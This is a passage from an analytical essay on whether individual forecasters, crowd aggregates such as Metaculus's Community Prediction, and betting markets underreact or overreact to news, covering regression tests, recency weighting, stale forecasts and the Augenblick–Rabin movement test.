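The Fed comparison is the strongest part of the case. The coefficients for nominal GDP differ by far more than their standard errors, and Fed staff do not compete for clients. However, the staff overreacted when forecasting both kinds of government consumption, and they seem to have given too little weight to the consensus forecast for consumer prices.

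The staff forecast is also a joint product. When several economists agree on one number, many of their individual errors and overreactions cancel out, much as they do in an average. The lack of overreaction may therefore come from teamwork instead of honest reporting. Cornand and colleagues found the strongest overreaction among individual members of the Fed's interest-rate committee, who don't sell forecasts either. Professionals may overreact partly because they want to stand out, but this evidence can't separate that motive from overconfidence.

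Exaggeration mostly helps people who use only the average forecast. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that it makes the consensus 30 to 100 percent more precise than the average of the forecasters' true beliefs. But they also estimate that true beliefs are 20 to 80 percent less dispersed than the submitted forecasts, so exaggeration makes surveys a poor guide to disagreement.

They also found that the usual regression understates the consensus lag, because noise in public information moves every forecast the same way and pushes the consensus coefficient towards zero. To remove this shared noise, they compared each panelist's revision with the average revision in the same quarter. The average estimated gain fell from 0.75 to 0.5. In the noisy-information model, that corresponds to a rise in the consensus coefficient from 0.33 to 1. Reporting noise biases the new gain estimate upwards, so the true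 gain may be lower still.

### Revisions that come in jumps

Many forecasters leave a forecast unchanged for a while and then revise it by a lot, perhaps because each revision takes work or has to be explained to clients. Suppose a forecaster revises only when her belief is at least half a point from her published number. Her belief rises from 2.0 to 2.3 percent in one month and to 2.6 percent in the next, so she publishes 2.0, 2.0 and 2.6. Her last revision is 0.6 points, twice as large as that month's news.

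The standard regression of forecast errors on revisions would not show overreaction in a forecaster who leaves her forecast unchanged for a while and then jumps, even though the jump looks like overreaction. When she revises, she moves to her true belief, so her error is unrelated to anything she knew, including the size of the jump. When she does not revise, the revision is zero and adds nothing to the covariance. Her individual coefficient is therefore about zero. The average forecast across many such forecasters does lag, as in the sticky-information model.

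Infrequent revision can add to the consensus lag, but a negative individual coefficient must have another cause, such as overconfidence or strategic behaviour. Infrequent revision probably has little effect on GDP forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, because very few panelists keep the same forecast from one quarter to the next.

### Fuhrer's evidence that individuals underreact

Fuhrer disputes that individual forecasters overreact and calls underreaction the most robust feature of the individual forecasts he studied. He considers the regression by Bordalo and colleagues a weak test of overreaction, although he accepts that it shows that forecast errors are predictable.

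Bordalo and colleagues test whether revisions predict later errors. Fuhrer looks at the revisions themselves and finds that earlier forecasts predict them, which should not happen if forecasters use their information well. Forecasters who were above the previous round's consensus tend to revise down, and those below it tend to revise up. Fuhrer infers that they anchor their revisions to their own old forecasts and so give too little weight to news.

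But a revision can depend on an old forecast for other reasons. Suppose a panelist forecast 3 percent last quarter and then learns that the median forecast was 2.5 percent. The median is new information to her, so if she respects her colleagues' judgement, she should cut her forecast. Fuhrer agrees that using the median in this way is reasonable.

Reporting noise has the same effect, because a forecast that was too high by accident will probably come down next time. Overreaction also has this effect if forecasters undo last quarter's exaggeration when they revise, as diagnostic expectations imply.

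Fuhrer's results are good evidence that forecast revisions are partly predictable, but they don't establish that individuals underreact. The results of Adam and colleagues suggest that the same people may both stay close to their old forecasts and overreact to private information.

### Slopes that change over time

Both regressions usually estimate a single slope from several decades of data. Roman Frydman and Joshua Stillwagon present evidence that the slopes shift over time, so a single estimate can average across periods without fitting any of them.

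Suppose forecasters overreact with a coefficient of −0.4 in turbulent years and underreact with +0.4 in calm ones. There are equally many of both, but revisions have four times the variance in turbulent years. The combined coefficient is

(4 × −0.4 + 1 × 0.4) / 5 = −0.24

An economist would conclude that forecasters moderately overreact, although they never behave that way. Other results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a lower consensus coefficient in recessions, and in Broer and Kohlhas's regressions, individual overreaction in real GDP forecasts nearly disappeared after 1992. A long-run coefficient is therefore a poor basis for correcting this quarter's forecast by a precise amount. This is also true of the consensus coefficient, even though its sign is more stable.

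Learning about a changing economy can also make errors look predictable afterwards, even if nobody could have predicted them at the time.

Short samples are a smaller problem. They can bias these regressions when the predictor is persistent, but for most variables an individual's forecast revisions are almost unrelated from one quarter to the next. Bordalo and colleagues found very similar median coefficients after correcting for this bias. Forecasters' lasting optimism and pessimism bias the pooled coefficient upwards, which tends to hide overreaction.

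### Moderate and extreme news

The slope may also depend on how large the news is. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar, 2022) studied 63,601 forecasts of annual sales growth for companies in major stock indexes around the world. It plotted the average error of analysts' consensus forecasts against the size of the revision, without assuming a straight line.

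The relationship between forecast revisions and errors was S-shaped. After moderate revisions, errors had the same sign as the revision, so the consensus had underreacted. For very large revisions the relationship reversed, and larger upward revisions were followed by worse disappointments. The pattern appeared inside and outside the US and in most industries.

Larsen-Hallock and colleagues explain it by proposing that analysts apply a simple rule to a complicated series. In their model, a company's sales growth has a lasting component and a temporary one, and only the temporary component produces extreme values. A very large jump in sales is therefore likely to be temporary. Analysts in the model ignore this and revise their forecasts by the same fraction of every surprise, whatever its size.

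Suppose 95 percent of surprises are 10 points in size and half of each one lasts. The other 5 percent are 50 points in size and only a tenth lasts. The correct forecast change is then 5 points in both cases. An analyst who fits one fraction to all the data would use about 0.27:

| Size of surprise | Correct change in forecast | Change with the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5.0 | 2.7 |
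| 50 points | 5.0 | 13.6 |

A forecaster might underreact to ordinary news and overreact to extreme news. If the two mistakes cancel out, the standard regression would give a coefficient of zero. A coefficient near zero is therefore weak evidence that forecasters are rational. The estimate also depends on how many extreme events the sample contains and on how strictly economists remove outliers.

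Bordalo and colleagues had also simulated rational forecasters in an economy with many extreme shocks, and the forecasters' errors remained unpredictable. This rules out extreme shocks alone as an explanation, but not extreme shocks combined with forecasters who use too simple a rule.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond sales. The data are averages, so they can't show whether individual analysts respond the same way. A macroeconomic series has only a few hundred quarters and few extreme events, so the curve would be hard to detect there.

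### From firm to open

The firmest finding is that the consensus underreacts in most macroeconomic forecasts up to a year ahead. Reporting noise and exaggeration of private views largely cancel out in an average, and neither causes underreaction. Shared noise makes the underreaction look smaller than it is. However, the finding covers the average response over long periods, and the sales forecasts suggest it may not hold after extraordinary news.

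The finding that the consensus coefficient exceeds the individual one is almost as firm. Reporting noise could also produce this gap, so the experiment by Duffy and colleagues remains the best evidence that private signals cause it.

The finding of individual overreaction depends more on the specification than the finding of consensus underreaction does. The estimated coefficient has a fairly consistent sign for many US variables, but its size depends on reporting noise, the treatment of outliers and the years included. A typical coefficient of −0.2 may well overstate how far beliefs move beyond what the evidence justifies. For unemployment and short-term interest rates, the coefficient is usually positive, which indicates underreaction.

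We do not yet know whether professionals believe the exaggerated numbers they submit. To find out, researchers would need to know what the same people forecast when nobody else will see the number and they are paid only for accuracy.

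## How much lag do crowd platforms add through stale forecasts?

A crowd platform's aggregate may still count forecasts that people submitted months ago and haven't looked at since, unlike a periodic panel's consensus or a market price. These stale forecasts make the aggregate lag the news even if everyone who returns to the question responds perfectly. This is the same effect as in the sticky-information model, except that a platform directly records who has updated. The length of the lag depends on how many people return and how much weight the platform gives their forecasts.

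### How Metaculus weights old and new forecasts

Metaculus publishes a recency-weighted median called the Community Prediction. For a yes-or-no question, the calculation has four steps:

1. Keep only the latest forecast from each person.
2. Number these forecasts from 1 (the oldest) to N (the newest).
3. Give the n-th forecast a weight of e^√n.
4. Sort the forecasts by probability and take the one at which the running total of the weights reaches half.

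With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast has a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The 50th-oldest has a weight of about 1,200, and the oldest has a weight of 2.7. The weights total about 408,000, so the newest forecast accounts for 5.4 percent of the total and the newest 12 for almost exactly half. Nobody can gain extra weight by forecasting repeatedly, because only each person's latest forecast counts.

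The number of people who hold half the weight grows roughly with the square root of the crowd's size. With 1,800 forecasters, it is about 57, which is more people than in the smaller crowd but only 3 percent of the forecasters instead of 12 percent.

Suppose 100 people have forecasts spread evenly between 20 and 40 percent, and a forecast's age is unrelated to its value. Then news arrives, and everyone who returns to the question moves to 60 percent. The table compares the Community Prediction with the unweighted median and mean of the same forecasts.

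| People who have updated | Their share of the weight | Community Prediction | Unweighted median | Unweighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 24% | 33% | 31% | 32% |
| 10 | 43% | 38% | 31% | 33% |
| 12 | 49.8% | 40% | 31% | 34% |
| 13 | 53% | 60% | 32% | 34% |
| 30 | 84% | 60% | 34% | 39% |
| 51 | 97% | 60% | 60% | 45% |

While the people who have updated hold less than half the weight, either median can only rise towards the top of the old range. Once they hold more than half, it jumps to the new forecasts. The mean moves steadily but does not reach 60 percent until everyone has updated. A sudden jump in a median can therefore come some time after the news that caused it. In practice, people who update don't all choose the same number, so the jump is usually less sharp.

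If five people a day return, the Community Prediction in this example reaches 60 percent on the third day and the unweighted median on the eleventh. With 1,800 forecasters and the same five people a day, the Community Prediction takes 12 days to get there and the unweighted median takes about six months. Recency weighting therefore removes most of the lag from stale forecasts, as long as people keep returning.

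On questions about dates and quantities, forecasters submit a whole probability distribution. Metaculus averages these distributions, giving more weight to recent ones, and displays the median of the result. Suppose old forecasts centre on 2040 and new ones on 2032, with the same wide, symmetrical spread. When each group has half the weight, the combined median is 2036. As the new forecasts gain weight, the median moves gradually because the distributions overlap, so there is less of a jump but also no point at which the old forecasts suddenly stop affecting it.

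### Forecasts that nobody revisits

Recency weighting uses the order of the forecasts rather than their age. If a question receives no new forecasts for a year, the most recent one still gets the largest weight, so the weighting can't correct for staleness when all the forecasts are old.

A forecast can also go stale without any obvious news. Suppose an event has a 30 percent chance of happening within a year, and its chance of happening on any given day stays the same until it happens. If six months pass without it, the probability that it will happen by the end of the year should fall to 16 percent. Someone who forecast 30 percent on the first day and never updated is then 14 points too high.

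Metaculus now withdraws old forecasts automatically. By default, a forecast stops counting after 10 percent of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. That is about 36 days for a one-year question and two years for a twenty-year question. Forecasters get a reminder email beforehand and can change the percentage in their settings. After a withdrawal, they earn no score on the question until they forecast again. Withdrawal doesn't change the earlier history of the Community Prediction.

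A limit proportional to a question's lifetime works well for the gradual decline in the example. After 10 percent of the year, the correct probability has fallen from 30 to 27.5 percent, so the forecast drops out when it is only 2.5 points too high. The same is true of a twenty-year question with a 30 percent chance. But news doesn't arrive more slowly on longer questions, so a forecast on the twenty-year question can stay in the aggregate through twenty times as much news before the platform removes it.

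In February 2025, Metaculus told users that they could now withdraw forecasts manually. It had introduced or at least announced automatic withdrawal by 18 June 2025, when it published a post called "Important Updates to Prediction Auto-withdrawal". It is unclear from the FAQ whether automatic withdrawal applies to forecasts made before it existed, which matters for long-running questions because many of their forecasts may date from earlier years.

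Suppose 80 of 100 forecasters left long ago and the other 20 have updated recently. The 80 old forecasts hold 31 percent of the weight, enough to pull the median towards them. If Metaculus withdraws them, the newest five of the remaining 20 hold just over half the weight. The aggregate then responds to news much faster, but five people with unusual views can also move it a long way.

Withdrawing a forecast can change the aggregate even when nobody has changed their mind. In an example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80, 60 and 20 percent, and the Community Prediction drops from 60 to 50 percent when the person at 60 leaves. The example ignores recency weights, which would put the Community Prediction at 20 percent if the person at 20 had forecast last. One departure has a tiny effect in a large crowd, but many forecasts from a question's opening weeks may expire at about the same time.

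### Who comes back after news

So far, we have assumed that the people who return to update their forecasts are typical of the crowd. But people choose whether to return, and those who think the news is important have more reason to do so.

Scoring rules strengthen this tendency. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that the crowd platform gives a forecaster a Brier score for each day. On a yes-or-no question, the platform adds up the squared errors for both answers, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Suppose a forecaster's standing forecast is 30 percent and she thinks the news has raised the probability to 60. Each day she waits to update worsens her expected score for that day by 0.18. If she thinks the probability has only risen to 35 percent, waiting worsens it by 0.005, or 1/36 as much. She may reasonably decide that the smaller update isn't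 worth her time.

The people most moved by the news may update first, so recency weighting can make the aggregate overshoot. Suppose 100 people all forecast 30 percent before some news arrives. If everyone reconsidered at once, 20 would stay at 30 percent and groups of 20 would choose 35, 40, 45 and 50 percent. The median and mean would both be 40 percent, which is the correct answer in this example. Instead, those who would change their forecasts most come back first, and those who would stay at 30 percent never come back.

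| Latest group to return | Community Prediction | Unweighted median | Unweighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Those who choose 50% | 50% | 30% | 34% |
| Those who choose 45% | 45% | 30% | 37% |
| Those who choose 40% | 40% | 40% | 39% |
| Those who choose 35% | 35% | 40% | 40% |

The Community Prediction first overshoots by ten points, then drifts back and ends five points too low because the last people to return were among those who revised their forecasts least. The newest 20 forecasts hold 69 percent of the weight at every stage, so the aggregate follows the most recent forecasters. The unweighted mean is slower but never overshoots. Real crowds don't return in such an orderly sequence, and if the order were random, recency weighting would add noise without favouring large changes. Still, a jump and reversal in the aggregate doesn't prove that the typical forecaster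 overreacted.

Alerts can also affect the order in which people update. In *New Global Notifications Keep You Current* (2023), Metaculus offered to notify people when questions they had forecast moved significantly. The first people to update may trigger alerts that bring back others who hadn't seen the news, and the aggregate may keep moving in the same direction for a while. But an alert may also bring back people who think the crowd has moved too far.

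A forecaster who has seen the news and still believes her old number can help by reaffirming it, which makes it count as one of the newest forecasts. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* announced a button for this, and users can sort their questions to find their oldest forecasts. If everyone who considered the news either updated or reaffirmed, the newest forecasts would no longer come mainly from people who had changed their minds, though they would still overrepresent people who follow the topic closely.

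Recency weighting may favour good forecasters as well as fresh information. Himmelstein (2021) lists a tendency to revise beliefs in small steps among the predictors of a forecaster's accuracy, though past accuracy is a better predictor. People who make frequent small revisions will usually have some of the most recent forecasts, so recency weighting gives them more weight.

Some evidence points in the other direction, but it is hard to interpret. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*, a forum post, found that forecasts were less accurate on questions where they had moved more. One reader suggested that people update most on topics they care about, where they may also be most biased. Another pointed out that forecasts might just move more when the early ones were wrong. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since a difficult question will produce both more movement and larger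 errors. A fair test would compare people who updated with those who didn't, on the same question and the same day.

### Tests of different weights

Discarding old forecasts also makes the crowd smaller. Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023), in *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*, discuss how to balance recency against crowd size, using volunteers' forecasts of geopolitical events and the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters.

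The best balance between fresh and stale forecasts depends on how much has changed, so a fixed rule can't be right in every case. Suppose individual forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a crowd consists of 10 fresh forecasts and 40 stale ones. The average of the 10 fresh forecasts has a typical error of 4.7 points. If the news should move the forecast by 10 points, including the stale forecasts raises the typical error to 8.3 points, because the average then moves only 2 points. If the news should move it by only 3 points, including them lowers the typical error to 3.2 points.

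Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025), in *Kairosis*, propose weighting each forecast by the estimated probability that it came after the most recent change in the pattern of forecasts. To estimate this, they sort probabilities into five equal ranges and calculate, for every moment in a question's history, how likely it is that forecasts before and after that moment follow different patterns. Older forecasts lose weight gradually if the pattern never seems to change, but if there is one obvious break, forecasts from before it get almost no weight.

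One of their examples is a Metaculus question from 2017 on whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019. After a burst of higher forecasts in early August, the method gave weights of 0.8 to 1 to forecasts made since then and less than 0.25 to earlier ones, without using any information about what the news was.

They tested kairosis on 650 Metaculus questions, which on average were open for 145 days and received 893 forecasts. They scored each method early, midway and late in each question's open period. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. These scores run from 0 to 1, and always answering 50 percent would score 0.250.

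| Weights | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| Kairosis | 0.137 | 0.140 |
| Only the newest 20% of forecasts | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 | 0.149 |

The kairosis median did best, but on average it closed only about 6 percent of the gap between the unweighted median and a perfect forecast. Keeping only the newest fifth of forecasts did not improve the median's average score, and exponential decay made it worse.

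The decay may have been too fast. Each forecast had 90 percent of the weight of the next newer one, so the newest seven held about half the total weight, however large the crowd. With 893 forecasters, Metaculus' formula would spread half the weight over about 40 people. Much slower decay would weight forecasts almost equally, and equal weights scored better here.

Hassoun and colleagues did not test Metaculus' own formula. Their data also didn't identify forecasters, so even the unweighted median included forecasts that people had already replaced. Metaculus discards those before it applies any weights. Kairosis could therefore improve less on the actual Community Prediction than on the unweighted median, or not at all.

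*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* did test the weights from Metaculus. Applying them to the mean forecast on 899 questions improved the Brier score from 0.138 to 0.122, while the unweighted median scored 0.134. This gain is larger than the one kairosis achieved in its own test, but the questions and procedures differ, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. The result is good evidence that equal weights give old forecasts too much influence, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from fresher information and how much from giving more weight to active and perhaps better forecasters.

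The Good Judgment Project, which organised large volunteer crowds for a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence, also reduced the weight of older forecasts. It combined this time decay with extra weight for skilled forecasters and with extremizing, so we can't infer from its overall success how much the time decay contributed.

Weighting people by skill doesn't necessarily add much once an aggregate favours recent forecasts. Until November 2024, Metaculus calculated a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, with a model that calibrated and weighted each user. On questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. Atanasov (2024) nevertheless recommends small, select crowds, having found that elite forecasters perform better in both prediction markets and polls. A small group also has the practical advantage that an organiser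 can ask all its members to update at the same time.

If stale forecasts held the Community Prediction back for long, its daily changes should keep going in the same direction. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, another forum post, found only slight momentum from one day to the next (a correlation of roughly 0.1) on the questions with the most forecasters. Over two days, forecasts tended to reverse slightly. Changes were more likely to reverse on questions with fewer forecasters, which fits an aggregate in which a handful of recent forecasts hold half the weight.

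These results suggest that stale forecasts add little lag on busy questions, perhaps a day or two. But random movements caused by who forecasts next also tend to reverse, and they could hide a slower drift. We can also learn little from these results about quiet questions that stay open for decades, where the only forecasts available may be old.

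## Do crowd forecasters under- or overreact on resolved questions?

Even if everyone on a platform kept their forecasts up to date, the aggregate could still move too little or too much in response to news. Researchers can check this once the questions have resolved. In the Good Judgment Project, individual forecasters' probabilities moved about 20 percent more than they would have under rational updating, but there is much less evidence on aggregates.

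### Regressions with yes-or-no outcomes

The error-on-revision regression also works for probabilities if the outcome counts as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster goes from 40 to 60 percent, a revision of +0.2. Her error is +0.4 if the event happens and −0.6 if it doesn't, so her errors average zero if such events happen 60 percent of the time. If they happen 65 percent of the time, the average error is +0.05 and the slope is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, which indicates underreaction. If they happen 55 percent of the time, the slope is −0.25, which indicates overreaction.

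Over- and underreaction are hard to estimate precisely on resolved questions because the forecast errors are large. A forecast of 60 percent always misses by at least 40 points, while an inflation forecast can miss by a tenth of a point. If revisions have a standard deviation of 10 points and errors have one of 45 points, a standard error of 0.1 requires about 2,000 independent questions. Adding forecasters to the same questions helps little because the outcomes are the same.

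When Metaculus reviewed its record on AI, it had 64 resolved yes-or-no questions. Under the same assumptions, a sample of that size would give a standard error of about 0.56, too large to distinguish most of the slopes in the economic surveys from zero. The Community Prediction's Brier score on those questions was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. A crowd could get that score by either underreacting or overreacting, so the score alone doesn't show which it did.

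### Movement against uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that uses every change in a forecaster's probability, p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty, because forecasters should change their minds only as they learn.

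In their example, a forecast that two coin tosses will both come up heads starts at 25 percent, with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

| Tosses | Forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails first (two cases) | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |

The average movement across the four equally likely cases is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty. No single case has that movement, so the test has to average over many questions.

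Suppose someone's forecast of an election goes from 50 percent to 80, 40, 80, 40 and finally 100. The movement is 0.93, almost four times the initial uncertainty of 0.25. If her forecasts on many questions look like this, she is changing her mind far too much. One such path doesn't prove that, since the news may really have gone back and forth. Movement can't be negative, and a rational forecaster's movement must average 0.25 when she starts at 50 percent, so at most one path in twenty can exceed 5. Augenblick and Rabin lower that limit to 2.69 with a stricter argument. A single path can't prove that someone moves too little, because a rational forecaster may also reach the outcome in small steps.

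The reason for the equality is clearest for a single change from p to q:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational forecaster expects q to equal p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive, meaning too much movement, when forecasts tend to move back towards 50 percent, as they would if people had overreacted, and negative, meaning too little movement, when they tend to move away from 50 percent.

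This makes the test better at finding common biases than a momentum check, which looks at whether one change in a forecast predicts the next. Augenblick and Rabin simulated sets of 100 questions on which forecasters gave each signal somewhat too much weight. Their test detected the overreaction in 62 percent of the sets, while the momentum check detected it in 14 percent. The weak daily momentum in Metaculus forecasts is therefore not strong evidence that the forecasts respond correctly to new information.

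### Why a crowd can fail in the opposite direction

An average of rational forecasts need not pass either test. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, and each member of a large crowd gets an independent signal that is right 73 percent of the time. A rational member moves to a forecast of 73 or 27 percent, depending on the signal. A member who treats the evidence as 1.5 times as strong as it is, in log-odds, moves to 82 or 18 percent. Everyone then learns the outcome. The table shows forecasts after the signal in cases where the event will happen.

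| Forecast | After the signal | Movement / fall in uncertainty | Error-on-revision slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational individual | 73% or 27% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Overreacting individual | 82% or 18% | 1.22 | −0.27 |
| Average of rational crowd | 61% | 0.66 | 3.68 |
| Average of overreacting crowd | 65% | 0.59 | 2.41 |

The members' average forecast moves too little even though each member overreacts. The median would reach 82 percent because most of the signals are right, but it would still be too low.

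The ratio is a poor measure of how far an average lags. In this example, overreaction brings the crowd's average closer to the truth but lowers the ratio, because two medium steps have a smaller sum of squares than a small step and a large one. The regression slope correctly shows the smaller lag.

### Individuals in the Good Judgment Project

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events in the tournament between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' probabilities moved 20 percent more than the fall in uncertainty justified (a ratio of 1.20), and this excess was more than four times its standard error. The excess rises to 32 percent when the final step from each person's last forecast to the outcome is excluded.

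Excess movement depended partly on the individual forecaster. Among forecasters who were more active than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Across all forecasters, the correlation was only 0.23, probably because many made too few forecasts for their excess movement to be measured well.

Reporting noise would also add movement. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that, for beliefs near 50 percent, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 13 points to explain all the excess movement, and they consider that much noise implausible. Rounding to the nearest 10 points produces a standard deviation of only about 3. Smaller reporting errors could still explain some of the excess.

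An overconfident first forecast is harder to separate from overreaction. Suppose a forecaster gives 80 percent to events that happen 60 percent of the time, and never updates before they resolve. Her initial uncertainty is 0.16, but the average movement at resolution is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28. She fails the test even though she never reacted to news after her first forecast. Excess movement is therefore good evidence against rational updating, but weaker evidence that people revise too far.

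### Small steps and accuracy

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how 515 of the project's forecasters updated on 481 questions. These forecasters worked alone and couldn't see anyone else's predictions. On average, they made two forecasts per question and revised by 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, the top 2 percent in each season, made 5.1 forecasts per question and revised by 11 points on average. They worked in teams, which may explain some of the difference.

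Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each forecaster's questions in half, measuring updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other. The table shows the Brier scores their model predicts for an untrained forecaster who is average in other respects. Brier scores range from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

| Habit | One standard deviation below average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|
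| Size of revisions | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the last one | 0.35 | 0.37 |

People who made small revisions were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. People who updated frequently started no better than others but improved more as a question went on. Telling forecasters to make smaller revisions would therefore not necessarily help them.

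The type of question matters too. On most of the questions, the status quo held until a deadline passed, and a forecaster who hardly revises can do well on those. On the remaining questions, the link between small revisions and accuracy was about a third as strong and not statistically significant, although fewer forecasters had answered enough of them.

To test whether the revisions were too large, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated each person's final forecasts as if all their revisions had been up to 30 percent smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the Brier scores up to 4 percent worse, while revisions 20 to 30 percent larger improved them by 0.3 percent. About 65 percent of forecasters would have done better with larger revisions and 25 percent with smaller ones. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that forecasters underreacted slightly.

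However, when they applied the movement test to the same people, they found too much movement. The excess was 0.074 for forecasters who made large revisions and 0.006 for those who made small ones, though the smaller figure was not quite statistically significant.

These results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. Multiplying every revision by the same factor multiplies the total change from the first forecast to the last by that factor, as long as the probability stays between 0 and 100 percent. The simulation therefore shows whether people's final forecasts were too close to their first ones, and swings along the way hardly affect it. The movement test counts those swings and is also affected by any overconfidence in the first forecast.

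Suppose a forecaster starts at 80 percent when the evidence supports 60, and later comes down to 70 although the evidence hasn't changed. She is underreacting by the simulation's measure, because a larger revision would have improved her final forecast. But her forecasts also fell back towards 50 percent, which is excess movement under the movement test. A forecaster can therefore start out overconfident and then correct herself too little. This account fits the calibration results, in which forecasters who made large, infrequent revisions had the largest gaps between their stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

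Satopää and co-authors divide forecast errors differently. They define bias as a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall, information as the part of the variation in forecasts that follows the outcomes, and noise as the rest of that variation. They find that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, which suggests that a crowd's average should swing less than its members' forecasts. This does not establish whether the average moves enough.

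### The movement test on Metaculus

The forum analysis that found Metaculus forecasts less accurate where they had moved more also applied the movement test to the Community Prediction, using only the second half of each question's open period because early forecasts may be less reliable. Across 5,335 questions, average movement was 0.0238 and the average fall in uncertainty was 0.0191, a ratio of about 1.25. The ratio was about 1.5 for the 199 AI questions.

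These aggregates appear to have moved too much, but the analyst tested each question separately and could not reject rational updating. Such tests have little power because even a rational forecaster's movement varies widely between questions. They also don't show whether the average excess movement across all questions is larger than chance would produce.

The AI sample is especially small. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their test only for data with a total movement of at least 3, and the AI questions totaled about 4.4. The data also mix yes-or-no questions with questions about dates and quantities. A median date can fail the test even if everyone is rational, because a median can differ from the expected value.

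Even a reliable excess would not prove that the crowd overreacted. Recency weighting causes random fluctuations that add movement without any news. This extra movement could hide a slow response to real news, which by itself would lower the ratio.

### Prices that people trade on

In a betting market, a trader who correctly judges that the price has moved too little can profit by trading on it. Augenblick and Rabin tested prices from Betfair, a British betting exchange, during nearly 300,000 sporting contests. If prices update rationally, the ratio of price movement to uncertainty reduction should average about 1. The ratio was 1.046, or 1.012 without very small trades. These figures are averages across sports, and for American football the ratio was 1.16 even without those trades.

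The comparison with the 1.20 for individual forecasters is at most suggestive, because the difference may come from the events rather than from trading. The volunteers forecast political events over weeks or months, while Betfair's customers traded during matches that most of them could probably watch. Everyone sees a goal at the same time, so traders have little private information that the price could fail to reflect.

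*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) compares inflation forecasts from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on events, with the median forecast in a Reuters poll of professionals. Kalshi traders can buy contracts that pay a dollar if monthly US inflation exceeds a given level. If the contract for more than 0.2 percent costs 70 cents and the one for more than 0.3 percent costs 40 cents, the prices imply a 30 percent chance of inflation between the two. Angelini combined such prices into an average forecast at each of seven points between 30 days and one hour before each inflation release.

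He regressed the Kalshi forecast minus the Reuters median on the previous month's surprise, which is actual inflation minus the Reuters median for that month. The slope was −0.023, with a standard error of 0.107, based on 79 releases of overall and core inflation (which excludes food and energy). After inflation came in 0.1 points above the Reuters median, the next Kalshi forecast was on average only 0.002 points lower relative to the new Reuters median, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.023 points lower to 0.019 points higher.

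This shows that the market and the professionals did not respond very differently to the last surprise. It doesn't show that either responded correctly, because the regression does not include this month's inflation. Suppose last month's surprise should raise this month's forecast by 0.10 points, but Kalshi and Reuters each raise it by only 0.04. The gap between them is zero even though both have underreacted. Angelini warns only against concluding from the result that the market ignores recent news.

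The estimate is also sensitive to stale prices, some of which were almost a day old. When Angelini kept only prices no more than an hour old, the slope rose to 0.173, which was still not statistically different from zero.

A regression in Angelini's appendix is more informative about underreaction because it uses Kalshi's actual forecast errors. He regressed these errors on the previous month's inflation minus its recent three-month average. If traders had underreacted to unusually high inflation, the next figure should have tended to exceed their forecast, making the slope positive. The slope was −0.079, with a standard error of 0.088, so strong underreaction to the previous month's figure is unlikely, but slight underreaction or moderate overreaction is possible.

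The previous month's inflation is also public, so traders have little reason to react to it late. A closer equivalent of the consensus regression would use the change in the Kalshi forecast between two of the seven dates to predict the final error. That change would reflect whatever traders had learned in between, from public or private sources.

An average forecast can also miss part of the response to news. A positive surprise of 0.1 points raised the market's probability of inflation above 0.3 percent by about 4.7 percentage points, with the current Reuters forecast held constant. Traders may have become more worried about high inflation while their average forecast stayed close to the professionals'. However, prices reflect fees, attitudes to risk and thin trading as well as beliefs.

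### Individuals and crowds on the same questions

None of these studies tests both individual and consensus updating on the same platform questions. The closest substitute is to combine results from the Good Judgment Project. Augenblick and Rabin found that its individual forecasters revised their forecasts too much, while Baron and colleagues had to extremize the crowd's mean and median forecasts to get the best scores in the first year.

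By the movement test, movement in the step from a forecast to the outcome is too small on average exactly when the Brier score would improve if every forecast were extremized slightly, that is, pushed away from 50 percent in proportion to its distance from it. The need to extremize the crowd's forecasts therefore suggests that the crowd moved too little, at least over that final step.

Together, these results resemble the pattern in the economic surveys, where individuals overreact and their average underreacts. But the samples of questions and forecasters only partly overlap, and Baron and colleagues measured how extreme the forecasts were, not how they changed after news. Overconfident first forecasts could also explain much of the individual result. The same pattern is plausible for crowd forecasts of geopolitical events, but too few AI questions have resolved to tell whether it holds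 for them.

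## How should a moving median on an AI question be read?

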